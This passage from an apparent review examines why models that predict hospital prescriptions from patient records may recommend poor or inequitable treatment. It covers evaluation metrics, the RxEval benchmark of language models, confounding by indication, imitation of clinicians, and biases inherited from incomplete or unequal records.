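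Two language models also graded the prescriptions for overall clinical acceptability on a scale from 1 to 5. Both gave GAMENet's nearly identical lists the highest mark among the older methods, although one rated RETAIN equally high. The study used only 100 patients and default training settings, so GAMENet may have trained badly. Still, neither the Jaccard score nor the automated grades revealed the problem, which the researchers found by reading the lists.

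Common drugs also largely determine the average score in larger tests. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* divides the drugs in MIMIC-III into four groups by frequency and reports a Jaccard score for each group.

| Method | Rarest drugs | Second group | Third group | Most common drugs | All predictions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
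| Logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| RETAIN | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The pooled score of about 0.50 mostly reflects the most common drugs. When every drug counts equally, logistic regression scores 0.24 and RETAIN 0.23. RETAIN has the higher pooled score even though it does worse in three of the four groups. Doctors are least likely to need help with the most common drugs, so the pooled score is a poor measure of how useful either method would be.

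### Whole stays and drug classes

Chen and colleagues object to treating a whole stay as one target, mainly because the prescriptions from different moments of a stay overlap so little (an average Jaccard score of 0.054). This score probably exaggerates how much treatment changes. If a doctor orders torsemide on Monday and the order is still active on Thursday, the two days' orders can differ completely while the patient keeps taking the same drug. But the low overlap does make the whole-stay list a poor guide to what a doctor decides at any one moment. If a model correctly predicts all 20 drugs of a stay and the doctor orders two of them at a given moment, the predicted list has a Jaccard score of only 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 for that moment.

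The size of the target matters as much as its timing. The comparison of SEMPA with SafeDrug shows this unusually clearly. SEMPA's F1 score is 57.7% higher than SafeDrug's, but its Jaccard score is only 1.5% higher. The researchers calculated the F1 score by drug class and SEMPA's Jaccard score by exact drug name. For a single patient, the two measures are linked by

Jaccard = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

so SEMPA's F1 of 0.73 corresponds to a Jaccard score of about 0.57 by drug class. By exact name, the same prescriptions score 0.31.

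Because of such differences, scores from separate papers are hard to compare. According to Chen and colleagues, GAMENet's original test used 145 drug classes, SafeDrug's 131 and FLAME's 151. HADRec's data has 110 classes. On MIMIC-IV, GAMENet scored 0.419 in the test by Li and colleagues but 0.301 in the SEMPA test. Some researchers avoid the problem by sharing code. Wu and colleagues, for example, prepared their data with the program that SafeDrug's developers had released. Others acknowledge the problem, as *GRAIN* does when it describes another paper's published scores as reference points because that paper prepared and split its data differently.

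### RxEval: one prescribing moment at a time

Chen and colleagues built RxEval as an alternative. It has 1,547 multiple-choice questions about 584 MIMIC-IV patients, each covering one moment of a hospital stay. The model receives a description of the patient before admission, including allergies and drugs taken at home, followed by a timeline of laboratory results, procedures, X-ray and scan reports and earlier prescriptions. It must then choose which drugs to prescribe from a list that gives each drug's dose and route. On average, the list has seven options, of which two are correct.

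The correct options are the drugs that the doctors ordered. A language model writes the wrong ones as follows.

1. It explains step by step why the doctor ordered a particular drug. For example, an X-ray shows pneumonia, so the patient needs an antibiotic, and a penicillin allergy rules out the usual choices, which leaves levofloxacin.
2. It changes or ignores one step, such as the allergy, and chooses a drug that would then make sense. In this case it chooses amoxicillin-clavulanate, which contains a penicillin.
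3. Another check confirms that something in the patient's record rules the drug out, and that nobody could reject it without reading the record.

A doctor reviewed 95 of the wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable. Copying also helps less because Chen and colleagues kept a prescribing moment as a question only if at least one drug was newly chosen in response to something that had happened in hospital.

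### Results for 16 language models

Exact match is the share of questions on which a model chose all the correct drugs and no others. The table gives the May 2026 results as percentages.

| Model | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.7 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.1 | 70.6 |
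| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 58.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 10.3 | 57.3 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 16.7 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.9 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 53.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical) | 2.7 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 45.2 |
| Random choice | 1.1 | 31.3 |

In the RxEval paper, GPT-5 has the best exact match, at 48.7%. The abstract gives the best as 46.1%, but that is the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the best F1. Gemini includes more of the correct drugs (84.6% against 69.0%), and GPT-5 includes fewer wrong ones. The table has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how well current models perform.

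GPT-5 got 69.2% of questions completely right when there was one correct drug, but only 6.0% when there were seven or more. Extra medical training helped little, as each of the three medical models scored at most 2.2 points higher on F1 than a general model of the same family.

Some of the errors would be dangerous on a ward. GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin for a patient whose record listed an allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. Models often had the necessary information but did not use it. Chen and colleagues collected 137 questions on which two Gemini models had chosen a drug that the patient was allergic to, and corrected 117 of the errors by repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt.

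RxEval has some of the weaknesses it was meant to avoid. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract each patient's history from clinical notes, and told it to include only facts from before the admission. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this instruction may not remove all hindsight, because clinicians may have already known the diagnosis when they chose which symptoms to mention. GPT-5 models also wrote the questions, and some of those models were then tested on them. Choosing the right drug from seven options is also easier than naming it without any options.

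### Equally good alternatives

Often more than one drug would be a reasonable choice. Chen and colleagues give the example of metoprolol and carvedilol, two beta blockers for heart failure. If a model predicts carvedilol and the doctor ordered metoprolol, a test that requires the exact name counts the prediction as wrong. This is one reason Chen and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions, which always include the ordered drug and are meant to have clearly wrong alternatives.

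Scoring by drug class solves this case, because both drugs are in C07A, but not others. Doctors often treat high blood pressure with either lisinopril or losartan, which are in different classes (C09A and C09C). Suppose a model correctly predicts four of Mrs Hale's five November drug classes but predicts losartan's class instead of lisinopril's. Its Jaccard score is 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. If it predicted only the four correct classes, it would score 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80.

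The usual scores therefore penalise some sensible prescriptions, so they can understate a model's quality as well as overstate it, and the score alone does not show which has happened. In one SEMPA example, the system replaced warfarin with apixaban for a patient with kidney disease, citing a lower risk of bleeding. Scoring by exact drug name counts this as an error, but scoring by drug class counts it as a perfect match.

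### Memorised test data

A language model could also score well because its training data included the test cases. MIMIC's data agreement forbids users from sharing the records, and RxEval's questions are available only under a similar agreement, so neither should appear on public websites. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

SEMPA's developers checked whether the language models they used could produce MIMIC-IV prescriptions from memory, and found no sign that they could. This is reassuring, though a model may have learned from a record it cannot reproduce.

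The risk is greater for models that developers have deliberately trained on MIMIC. Zhu and colleagues used one called DiagGym, whose developers haven't published the list of its training patients, so a test on MIMIC-IV may include cases from its training data. To check, Zhu and colleagues also ran it on 225 cases that its developers had kept out of training, and again found no sign of memorisation.

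### Testing at a second hospital

Only 7 of the 84 studies that Hama and colleagues reviewed tested whether their models worked beyond the original setting. Four used data from other places, two used data from later years and three tested different groups of patients; some did more than one. The review covers models that use sequences of diagnosis codes to predict outcomes, mostly future diagnoses, heart failure and death. Its search ended in May 2023, and Fan and colleagues have since tested FLAME's drug predictions on patients from other hospitals.

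Hama and colleagues also judged 59 of the 84 studies (70%) to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of problems with the data analysis. The most common reason was having too few patients with the outcome relative to those without it. A single reviewer made these judgements, using a checklist that was not designed for neural networks.

LeakBench illustrates how much a model's accuracy can vary between hospitals. On almost 1.8 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, a model predicting deaths had an AUC of 0.925 overall but only 0.866 at the hospital where it did worst. When Bao and colleagues left out one hospital at a time and trained on the rest, about a quarter of the cases at the omitted hospitals contained codes that had not appeared in training. The model still ranked those patients fairly well, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.96.

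Drug predictions may transfer less well between hospitals than predictions of death. Death is the same outcome everywhere, but hospitals stock different drugs, and Chen and colleagues note that some drugs in RxEval aren't available in every country. A model trained in Boston could choose a suitable drug that another hospital doesn't stock.

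## Why can a model that predicts prescriptions well still recommend the wrong treatment?

Even a drug model that has no leaked inputs, predicts each prescribing moment separately and works equally well at every hospital forecasts only what clinicians prescribe. A patient needs to know which drug would leave her better off, and that may not be the drug the model predicts.

### The probability of a treatment and its effect

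Take a patient with record x and a choice between drugs A and B. A model trained on prescriptions estimates

P(A | x)

which is the probability that a clinician gives A to a patient with this record. A recommendation needs the treatment effect, the difference between the patient's outcome with one drug and with the other. If the outcome is death, the effect is

P(death | do(A), x) − P(death | do(B), x)

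The "do" means giving the drug regardless of what the clinician would have chosen, as in a randomised trial. A negative result favours A.

*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) uses this notation to separate treating patients well from imitating clinicians. Treating well means finding the rule that gives patients the highest expected utility, a number that combines everything they care about, such as strokes and side effects. Imitation means finding the rule closest to what clinicians already do, regardless of utility. LEAP's first round of training, which raises the probability of each recorded drug, is imitation.

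Weisenthal imagines doctors who prescribe statins based only on cholesterol levels. A model that copied them perfectly would not use information about whether the patients later had heart attacks, even if the records contained every heart attack.

### Two drugs and 2,000 patients

The following invented hospital has 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases of the same disease.

| Severity | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
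|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A | 800 | 240 | 30% |
| Severe | B | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Mild | A | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Mild | B | 800 | 64 | 8% |

Suppose severity is the only thing that affects both the doctors' choice and survival. Within each severity group, the patients on A and B are then comparable, and A is the better drug in both. It lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in severe cases and by 3 points in mild ones. The doctors give A to most patients with severe cases but B to most with mild ones, perhaps because they think of A as a drug for serious illness.

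A model trained on these records learns that P(B | mild) = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80, so it recommends B for every mild patient. More data would not correct this, because a million patients treated the same way would only make the estimate of 0.80 more precise.

We can calculate how many of the 2,000 patients would die under each rule and how often the rule matches the recorded prescription. With one drug per patient, the match rate equals the average Jaccard score.

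| Rule | Deaths | Agreement with the record |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors did | 394 | 100% |
| Imitation (the usual drug for each severity) | 380 | 80% |
| A for everyone | 350 | 50% |
| B for everyone | 480 | 50% |

The best and worst rules get the same agreement score, and imitation scores higher than both. Imitation also leads to 14 fewer deaths than the doctors' choices did. It moves 200 severe patients from B to A, preventing 20 deaths, and 200 mild patients from A to B, causing 6. Copying the usual choice can therefore improve care where that choice is right, but it makes care worse where that choice is wrong.

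### When the record omits severity

Now suppose nobody recorded severity. Each drug went to 1,000 patients, so imitation gives each a probability of 0.50 and has no preference. An obvious alternative is to rank the drugs by how the patients did:

- A: (240 + 10) ÷ 1,000 = 25% died
- B: (80 + 64) ÷ 1,000 = 14.4% died

Although A is better for both groups, it now looks far worse because 80% of the patients on A were severe cases, compared with 20% of those on B. This is confounding by indication, the distortion that arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome. If a hospital followed the raw death rates, it would give B to everyone and 480 patients would die, 86 more than under the doctors' choices.

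If the record includes severity, a researcher can compare the drugs within each severity group, as the first table does. Methods that adjust for confounding extend this comparison to many variables, but they can only adjust for what the record contains. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists some of what the record leaves out, including informal impressions of frailty, unrecorded family preferences, and a clinician's unspoken sense of how sick someone is.

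The same confounding affects generative event models such as Comet. If the model simulates the months after an order for drug A and after an order for drug B, the difference in outcomes partly reflects differences between the patients who get each drug, except where the record captures those differences.

### Digoxin, a real case

Digoxin treats heart failure and atrial fibrillation, both of which Mrs Hale has. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) pooled observational studies and randomised trials of the drug. In the studies that compared treated and untreated patients without adjustment, those on digoxin were about 1.7 times as likely to die, but they were also older, had weaker hearts and more often had diabetes. In the randomised trials, digoxin had no effect on deaths, and across all types of study it slightly reduced hospital admissions. Adjusting for the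 recorded differences did not make the observational results match those of the trials, and Ziff and colleagues concluded that "prescription biases limit the value of observational data".

*Digoxin Use and Adverse Outcomes in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* treats the link between digoxin and death as valid because it appeared both in cohort studies and in later re-analyses of trial data. But these re-analyses usually compare patients whose doctors chose digoxin with patients whose doctors did not, so they can have the same confounding as the cohort studies. *Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation*, a more recent review, attributes the link to confounding rather than to the drug. It cites a randomised trial in which low-dose digoxin controlled the resting heart rate about as well as the beta blocker bisoprolol, with fewer adverse effects.

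*Trials are best, ignore the rest*, Cole's editorial on the review by Ziff and colleagues, notes that many clinicians still treat digoxin as a last resort nearly 20 years after a large trial showed that it cut admissions for heart failure by 28%. Cole suggests that the worrying observational studies may be one reason. If so, confounded evidence has made doctors reluctant to prescribe digoxin, and a model trained on their prescriptions will copy that reluctance.

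### The case for copying clinicians

The best argument for imitation is that clinicians act on information that never reaches the record. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* gives an idea of how much their actions reveal. Its models, trained on 42.9 million admissions using only demographic and administrative data and first-day charges, predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that used the full record. The first-day charges, which record what clinicians ordered, contained much of their judgement about who was in danger.

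But a model that imitates prescriptions can't apply this judgement to the next patient. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same codes as Mrs Hale, and doctors give 800 of them an anticoagulant. They withhold it from the other 200 because those patients fall often or have had bleeds that nobody coded. The model recommends an anticoagulant for all 1,000 because their codes are identical and most such patients received one. Doctors' unrecorded knowledge is a stronger argument for keeping a clinician in charge of the decision than for copying past prescriptions.

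A simpler argument for imitating doctors is that common practice is often sound. Doctors learn from trials, guidelines, colleagues and their own patients, and a model that copies them reproduces some of what they learned. Weisenthal criticizes imitation but accepts that departing from standard practice can cause problems. One compromise is to choose the rule with the best expected outcome after subtracting a penalty for departing from what clinicians usually do.

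The quality of common practice varies. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, cite large studies in which care matched guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Care that departs from guidelines is not always bad. Kaul and Khurshid also cite a study that found doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which suggests that some departures are deliberate.

Routine prescribing can also compound errors. Kaul and Khurshid describe a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart disease who was taking diltiazem, a drug that can make the ankles swell. She took furosemide for the swelling, which worsened her potassium deficiency, and potassium tablets for the deficiency. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and lowered the furosemide dose. In other patients' records, swelling goes with furosemide and furosemide goes with potassium, so each step looks like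 normal treatment. A model that learns these associations and favours drugs the patient already takes would probably continue all three.

### Evidence for imitation in practice

Copying may help most where expertise is scarce. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, oncologists chose treatments for breast cancer cases with and without Watson for Oncology, a decision aid, combined with data on how real patients were treated. Oncologists who did not usually treat breast cancer chose an option the tool rated as recommended or worth considering in 75.5% of cases on their own and 95.3% with its help. Breast cancer specialists did so in about 89% of cases either way. This suggests such a tool can bring non-specialists closer to specialist practice. But the measure of a good choice was the tool's own rating, so the study does not show that any patient would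 have done better.

Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for training models to imitate clinicians in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*. They trained a network on primary-care visits by people aged 65 or over at Penn Medicine, an American health system. It predicts which diagnoses a clinician would record and which laboratory tests, scans and referrals they would order, but not which drugs they would prescribe. Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 visits. For each visit, they received a list of diagnoses and orders without knowing whether it came from a model or from the clinician who had treated the patient. They marked the items they disagreed with and any that were missing.

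The reviewers objected to the model's diagnosis lists about as often as to the real ones, but they objected to about 1.3 more items per visit in its order lists than in the real ones. Part of this gap may come from interchangeable tests, since a reviewer can object to one blood panel when another would do equally well. Still, the model had more trouble imitating clinicians' orders than their diagnoses. Blinded review also measures agreement among clinicians, but it is a better test than matching the record because it gives credit to reasonable alternatives.

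Streiffer and colleagues would keep patterns that reflect shared knowledge or efficient work and correct those that come from missed diagnoses or unequal access to care, but the records do not distinguish the two kinds.

### How much common practice is there to copy?

If imitation means following common practice, patients with the same disease should get broadly similar treatment. *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) checked this using records of about 250 million people from 11 databases in four countries. OHDSI is an international collaboration whose members convert their databases to a common format, run the same query locally and share only the totals.

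The researchers selected patients who had started drug treatment for type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, with at least a year of earlier records and three years of continuous treatment. For each patient, they listed the drugs in order of first use and called this list the treatment pathway. Then they counted the patients who shared each pathway.

| Disease | Patients | Pathway shared with nobody |
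|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 327,110 | 10% |
| High blood pressure | 1,182,792 | 24% |
| Depression | 264,841 | 11% |

Nearly 300,000 people with high blood pressure had a sequence of drugs that no other patient in the study had. Hripcsak and colleagues think much of this variation probably reflects ineffective differences in practice, and trial and error in diseases that are hard to treat. They suggest the variation may show that medicine has failed to agree on an effective treatment.

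The figures overstate the problem for a model that predicts one prescription at a time. With 30 drugs, there are 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 = 657,720 possible sequences of four different drugs, so a patient can have a unique pathway even if every step is common. The study also did not distinguish adding a drug from switching to it. First choices varied less than full pathways, at least in diabetes, where about three-quarters of patients started with metformin. Treatment also became more consistent between 2000 and 2012 in all three diseases.

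Even the first drug prescribed varied between places. Hydrochlorothiazide was the most common first drug for high blood pressure overall, but the British and Japanese databases showed no use of it, while a South Korean hospital used it heavily. Hripcsak and colleagues attribute this to formularies, the lists of drugs that a health system allows. A model trained on the South Korean records and one trained on the Japanese records could each predict local prescriptions well but recommend different drugs for the same patient, for reasons unrelated to the patient's biology.

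When OHDSI announced the study, Nigam Shah of Stanford University pointed out that the wide variation in second-line diabetes prescriptions could help researchers find out which drugs work better. In the two-drug example, we can tell that A is better for mild patients only because 200 of them received it. If every doctor had followed the usual practice, the records would contain no mild patients treated with A.

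### Would it help to copy only the best clinicians?

OrderRex, a prototype from Stanford, suggests orders that other doctors placed for similar patients, much like a shop's "customers also bought" feature. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex* asks whether past practice represents "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob". Jason Wang, Jonathan Chen and colleagues tried to answer this by training the system on different groups of clinicians.

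The researchers compared the number of each clinician's patients who died within 30 days with the number expected from the records. Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had clearly fewer deaths than expected and 110 had clearly more. The researchers trained the system separately on patients of the low-mortality clinicians, the high-mortality clinicians, and all clinicians. It then produced lists of orders for six common reasons for admission, which the researchers compared with clinical guidelines and with the orders for patients who had done better than expected. The table gives AUC scores, with the hospital's own hand-written order sets as a baseline.

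| Source of the orders | Match with guidelines | Match with care of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The model trained on all clinicians did at least as well as the one trained on selected clinicians. In *How should an algorithm generate recommendations for patient care?*, on Stanford's medical blog Scope, Chen explains that learning from everybody cancels out the unusual habits of individual doctors. The model trained on all clinicians also had five times as many training patients (5,230 against 1,046), which probably accounts for some of its lead.

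Averaging across doctors removes individual quirks, but not a mistake that most of them share. In the two-drug example, adding more clinicians who give B to mild patients changes nothing. Selecting good clinicians is also open to confounding, because doctors whose patients are sicker than the codes suggest will seem to have too many deaths, however well they treat them. Testing against patients who did better than expected comes closer to measuring outcomes than a Jaccard score does, but it doesn't show that the orders caused those patients to do well.

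Streiffer and colleagues selected clinicians by reputation instead. They asked primary-care staff to name colleagues who were good at diagnosis, identified 25 from the answers, and trained the network further on those clinicians' visits. On the full set of test visits, the retrained network had lower AUC scores than the original for both diagnoses and orders. The researchers caution that the 25 may have had more complicated patients, so the result doesn't separate the clinicians' skill from differences in their patients.

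### Recommenders that researchers call causal

Some medication recommenders use the methods and vocabulary of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. In *CausalMed*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) criticize most models for linking every diagnosis in a visit to every drug, which makes a painkiller that nearly everyone gets seem related to every disease.

CausalMed runs a search algorithm over the records to find which diagnoses, procedures and drugs lead to which others. If enteritis causes a patient's bleeding and a drug treats only the enteritis, the algorithm should remove the link between the drug and the bleeding. A statistical model then estimates the strength of each remaining link, and a neural network uses these estimates to predict the drugs.

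In CausalMed, Li, Liang and colleagues define diagnoses and procedures as the treatment variables and drugs as the outcome variables, so the model estimates how much a diagnosis raises the chance that a doctor prescribes a drug. For Mrs Hale, it might correctly attribute her apixaban to atrial fibrillation rather than diabetes. That could make its output easier to explain, but the model doesn't estimate how much apixaban lowers her risk of a stroke. The method doesn't use data on whether patients recovered, died or came back to hospital.

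CausalMed is trained to predict the recorded prescription, with a penalty for drug interactions much like SafeDrug's. On MIMIC-III, it predicted prescriptions slightly better than earlier models, with a Jaccard score of 0.539, compared with 0.531 for COGNet and 0.529 for MoleRec, a model based on the structure of drug molecules. Without its two causal components it scored 0.534, so they added only 0.005. In the two-drug hospital, a perfect version of CausalMed would correctly find that mild disease leads doctors to prescribe B, and would recommend B.

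Li, Liang and colleagues found that patients whose records were 80% to 90% similar had drug lists that were only 48.8% similar on average. They take this as a reason to personalise recommendations. The OHDSI results suggest another explanation, that doctors treat similar patients differently out of habit or because of local rules. A model that matched those differences more closely would score higher in either case.

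Other work follows the same pattern. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) begins its discussion of drug recommendation with the need to separate real therapeutic effects from artefacts of prescribing behaviour, but then cites the accuracy of CausalMed and a similar model, CRec, on MIMIC as evidence of progress. *CafeMed* (2025), a newer model with "causal" in its full title, reports the Jaccard score, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, the DDI rate and the average number of drugs.

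The reason is largely that researchers can score a model's predictions directly but not its recommendations. Every visit in MIMIC has a list of recorded drugs, so they can score any prediction immediately and compare the result with those of earlier models on the same data. No record contains the outcome a patient would have had on a different drug. MIMIC does record deaths, but using them to compare drugs requires adjusting for confounding, and researchers can disagree about whether the adjustment was good enough.

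Language models' treatment recommendations are also rarely tested against patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 clinical evaluations of language models that were nominally about treatment. In 702, guidelines or human opinion determined what counted as correct. Among all 4,609 evaluations in the review they started from, they found only 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions based on what happened to real patients.

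Agreement with clinicians is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. In one set of 5,105 examples from HealthBench, a test of medical answers, two clinicians and GPT-4.1 each judged whether an answer was factually correct. GPT-4.1 agreed with the clinicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Yet its judgments could have been anywhere from 66% to 100% accurate, depending on who was right in the disputed cases.

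Kaul and Khurshid want researchers to train models on long-term patient records that include outcomes, and to test whether the models can predict the results of past randomised trials. They accept that trials are an imperfect standard. Many are small or enrol only unusually healthy or uncomplicated patients, and most measure an average effect that may not hold for a particular person. A model that predicted trial results well could still be wrong about Mrs Hale, who has three chronic diseases and might not have qualified for the trials.

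## Which gaps and inequalities in past care does a model carry forward?

The invented hospital with two drugs and 2,000 patients kept accurate records, and its doctors chose drugs by severity alone. Real records omit many diagnoses, and real clinicians treat some groups of patients less than others. A model trained to reproduce these records learns their faults along with the good practice. Once clinicians follow its recommendations, the model also changes the records that its developers use to update it.

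### Diagnoses that nobody coded

A diagnosis code may be missing from a visit because the patient doesn't have the disease or because nobody coded it, and training treats both cases the same way. Bajor and Lasko had the same problem with drugs missing from medication lists.

Blood tests can show how often this happens. Researchers compared codes with test results for seven conditions that a blood test can define, including anaemia, high potassium and acute kidney injury. They used about 244,000 admissions between 2018 and 2022 at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and at Stanford's hospitals for children and adults. On average, only about 20% of admissions with an abnormal result had a matching code, while about 98% of those with a normal result had no code. A code is therefore much more informative than its absence. The 20% figure overstates how much important information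 is missing, because it counts mild abnormalities that a coder may reasonably leave out.

The two children's hospitals also coded differently. The odds that an admission had a code for a low count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, were 2.2 times as high at Stanford as at SickKids. For high potassium, they were 18.4 times as high. Test results differed much less. A model trained at Stanford would have far fewer codes to work from at SickKids, even for equally sick children.

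Lisinopril, which Mrs Hale takes, can raise potassium, so doctors often stop it when a patient's potassium is high. Suppose 1,000 patients take it and 100 of them develop high potassium. Doctors stop the drug in 80 of those 100, and in 90 of the other 900 for other reasons. Coders record the high potassium in only 20 of the 100 cases, picked at random. That leaves 980 patients without the code, and doctors stopped lisinopril in 64 + 90 = 154 of them, or 16%. If Mrs Hale has high potassium that nobody has coded, a model that uses only codes gives her a 16% chance of stopping the drug, while doctors who saw her result would stop it 80% of the time.

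Giving the model the test results themselves, as Comet and the Tokyo simulator do, can help, but not with depression or other conditions that no blood test defines. Hospitals also test at different rates (SickKids ordered fewer tests per day than Stanford) and use different normal ranges, so the same potassium level can count as normal in one hospital and abnormal in another. Using the measured value avoids the problem of different ranges, but results are still missing for tests that nobody ordered.

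Records can also be less complete for poorer patients. In a study of models that predict asthma in children, described in the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest children and 24% of better-off ones. The models' error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest group. The review also describes a model of social risk that worked about equally well across racial groups, so unequal performance is not inevitable.

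### Groups that received less treatment

*Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, another 2026 review, cites a study of 808 women who were eligible for statins because of artery disease. Black women had 0.53 times the other women's odds of taking one. If 60% of the other women took a statin, their odds would be 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. The odds for Black women would then be 0.53 × 1.5 = 0.80, so about 44% would take one, and a model trained on these records would learn that difference.

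If a model's inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, it will learn statin probabilities of about 0.44 for Black women and 0.60 for the other women. If it then recommends every drug with a probability above 0.5, it will recommend a statin to all of the other women and to none of the Black women. This widens the gap from 16 percentage points in past prescribing to 100 in the model's recommendations.

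Leaving race out of the inputs may change little, because other inputs, including a patient's drug history, carry some of the same information. Models such as EviDrug give higher scores to drugs that a patient already takes, so if a woman's doctors never prescribed her a statin, the model can give statins a lower score at every later visit.

*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) shows how a model can learn differences between groups from real decisions. The researchers trained a model to predict which children in an emergency department would be admitted to hospital. It was accurate, with an AUC of 0.92 using only information from the start of the visit. But a non-urgent triage score counted more heavily against admission for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, and an emergency score counted more heavily in favour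 of admission for White children. Part of this could reflect real differences between the groups' illnesses, and the model's internal weights can't rule that out.

### When the target measures care instead of need

The best-documented case of a model carrying forward inequality in past care is a risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The score's developers had excluded race from the inputs.

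At the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of Black patients above this threshold would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust make it harder to get care. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were. Recorded prescriptions have the same weakness, because they also reflect the care patients received, which depends on access as well as need.

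Obermeyer and colleagues tested changing the prediction target as a remedy. They trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
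| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed much more in which patients they selected than in how well they predicted. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

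Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest of them.

A better target is harder to find for drugs. Guidelines could supply one where they are clear, as they often are for statins, but many of Mrs Hale's treatment decisions involve several diseases at once. Counting chronic conditions also has a limit because it relies on diagnosis codes, and patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer codes.

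### Recent studies of treatment models

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a 2026 study, tested four models that predict which patients will drop out of drug treatment for opioid addiction. Among patients who stayed in treatment, the models wrongly predicted dropout 25 to 30 percentage points more often for Black patients than for White patients. Among patients who dropped out, the models correctly predicted it 22 to 25 points more often for Black patients. The models therefore gave Black patients higher risks in general. A clinic that used the predictions to offer extra support would give it to more Black patients, but a clinic that used them to ration places in treatment would turn away more Black patients who would have stayed.

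Evidence on language models is mixed. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* summarises a 2025 study of 1.7 million model responses to invented cases. Patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ were much more likely to be recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, and those labelled as high-income were more likely to be offered advanced scans. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, from Mount Sinai, the institution behind the research, describes these changes in recommendations as occasional.

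*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found almost no such bias, although American clinicians have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients. Young and Matthews gave 17 models the same cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, sometimes stating them and sometimes only implying them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger experiment was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but their smaller experiment couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Responses varied far more between models and settings than by race or sex. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

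These models learn from text of every kind, so their results are weak evidence about models trained only on prescriptions. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) suggests that training on medical data changes the direction of a model's errors without removing them. The researchers trained several types of network on either a healthcare dataset or general web text. The healthcare versions overprescribed pain relievers to some ethnic groups more than the web versions did, but showed less underprescription by ethnicity. They also tended to give elderly patients too few opioids, while the web versions gave them too many pain relievers.

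### Checking and correcting by group

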